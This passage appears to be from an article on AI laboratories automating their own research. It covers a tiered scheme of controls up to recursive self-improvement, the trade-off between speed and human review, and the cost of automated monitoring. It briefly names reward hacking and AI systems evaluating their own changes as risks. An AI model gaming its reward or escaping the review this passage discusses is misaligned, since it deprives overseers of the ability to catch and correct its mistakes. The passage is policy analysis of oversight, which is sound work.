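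| 4 | Most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of all experiments |

Karpathy's autoresearch would be at level 2. The difficult boundary is between levels 3 and 4, because somebody has to measure what share of the research AI does, and the companies now do that themselves. Anthropic's dispute with METR over its acceleration threshold suggests that even a numerical limit leaves a lot to argue about. The article also proposes that no single system should control the whole cycle, including evaluating its own changes. That rule is easier to check than a percentage, and it would make reward hacking easier to notice.

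### Speed against the cost of mistakes

Competition gives laboratories a strong reason to remove human steps. Suppose a project would take people 100 days and AI works 100 times as fast. Removing the last 5% of human work then cuts the project from 5.95 days to one. But without human review, some mistakes that people would have caught could cause incidents that halt all work. If each incident halted work for two weeks, review would save time overall only if it prevented one in more than about a third of projects. If each halted work for 180 days, review would be worthwhile if it prevented one incident in about every 36 projects.

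A laboratory that cared only about speed would therefore accept frequent incidents if each delayed it by just two weeks. This calculation leaves out the harm to companies like Hugging Face, and the laboratory doesn't bear most of that harm unless a court or regulator makes it pay. It also leaves out irreversible disasters, which no amount of saved time would justify. Investors may add to the pressure to move quickly. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares in November.

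Some oversight is faster than this. OpenAI's additional monitoring after the Hugging Face attack raised its compute costs by 20%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели*, 2026). A laboratory whose supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year would offset that increase in about ten weeks. Automated monitoring can therefore delay research much less than human review, but only if it catches what people would have caught, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder.

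Laboratories will probably first stop having people review code and small experiments, where checks take up a large share of the time and most mistakes do little harm. They have less to gain from removing people from decisions to start a large training run or release a model. A week of human review adds only about 8% to the length of a three-month run, and a mistake in one of these decisions could have serious consequences. A laboratory could then let the loop run by itself for most of the year and stop it only for a few large decisions.
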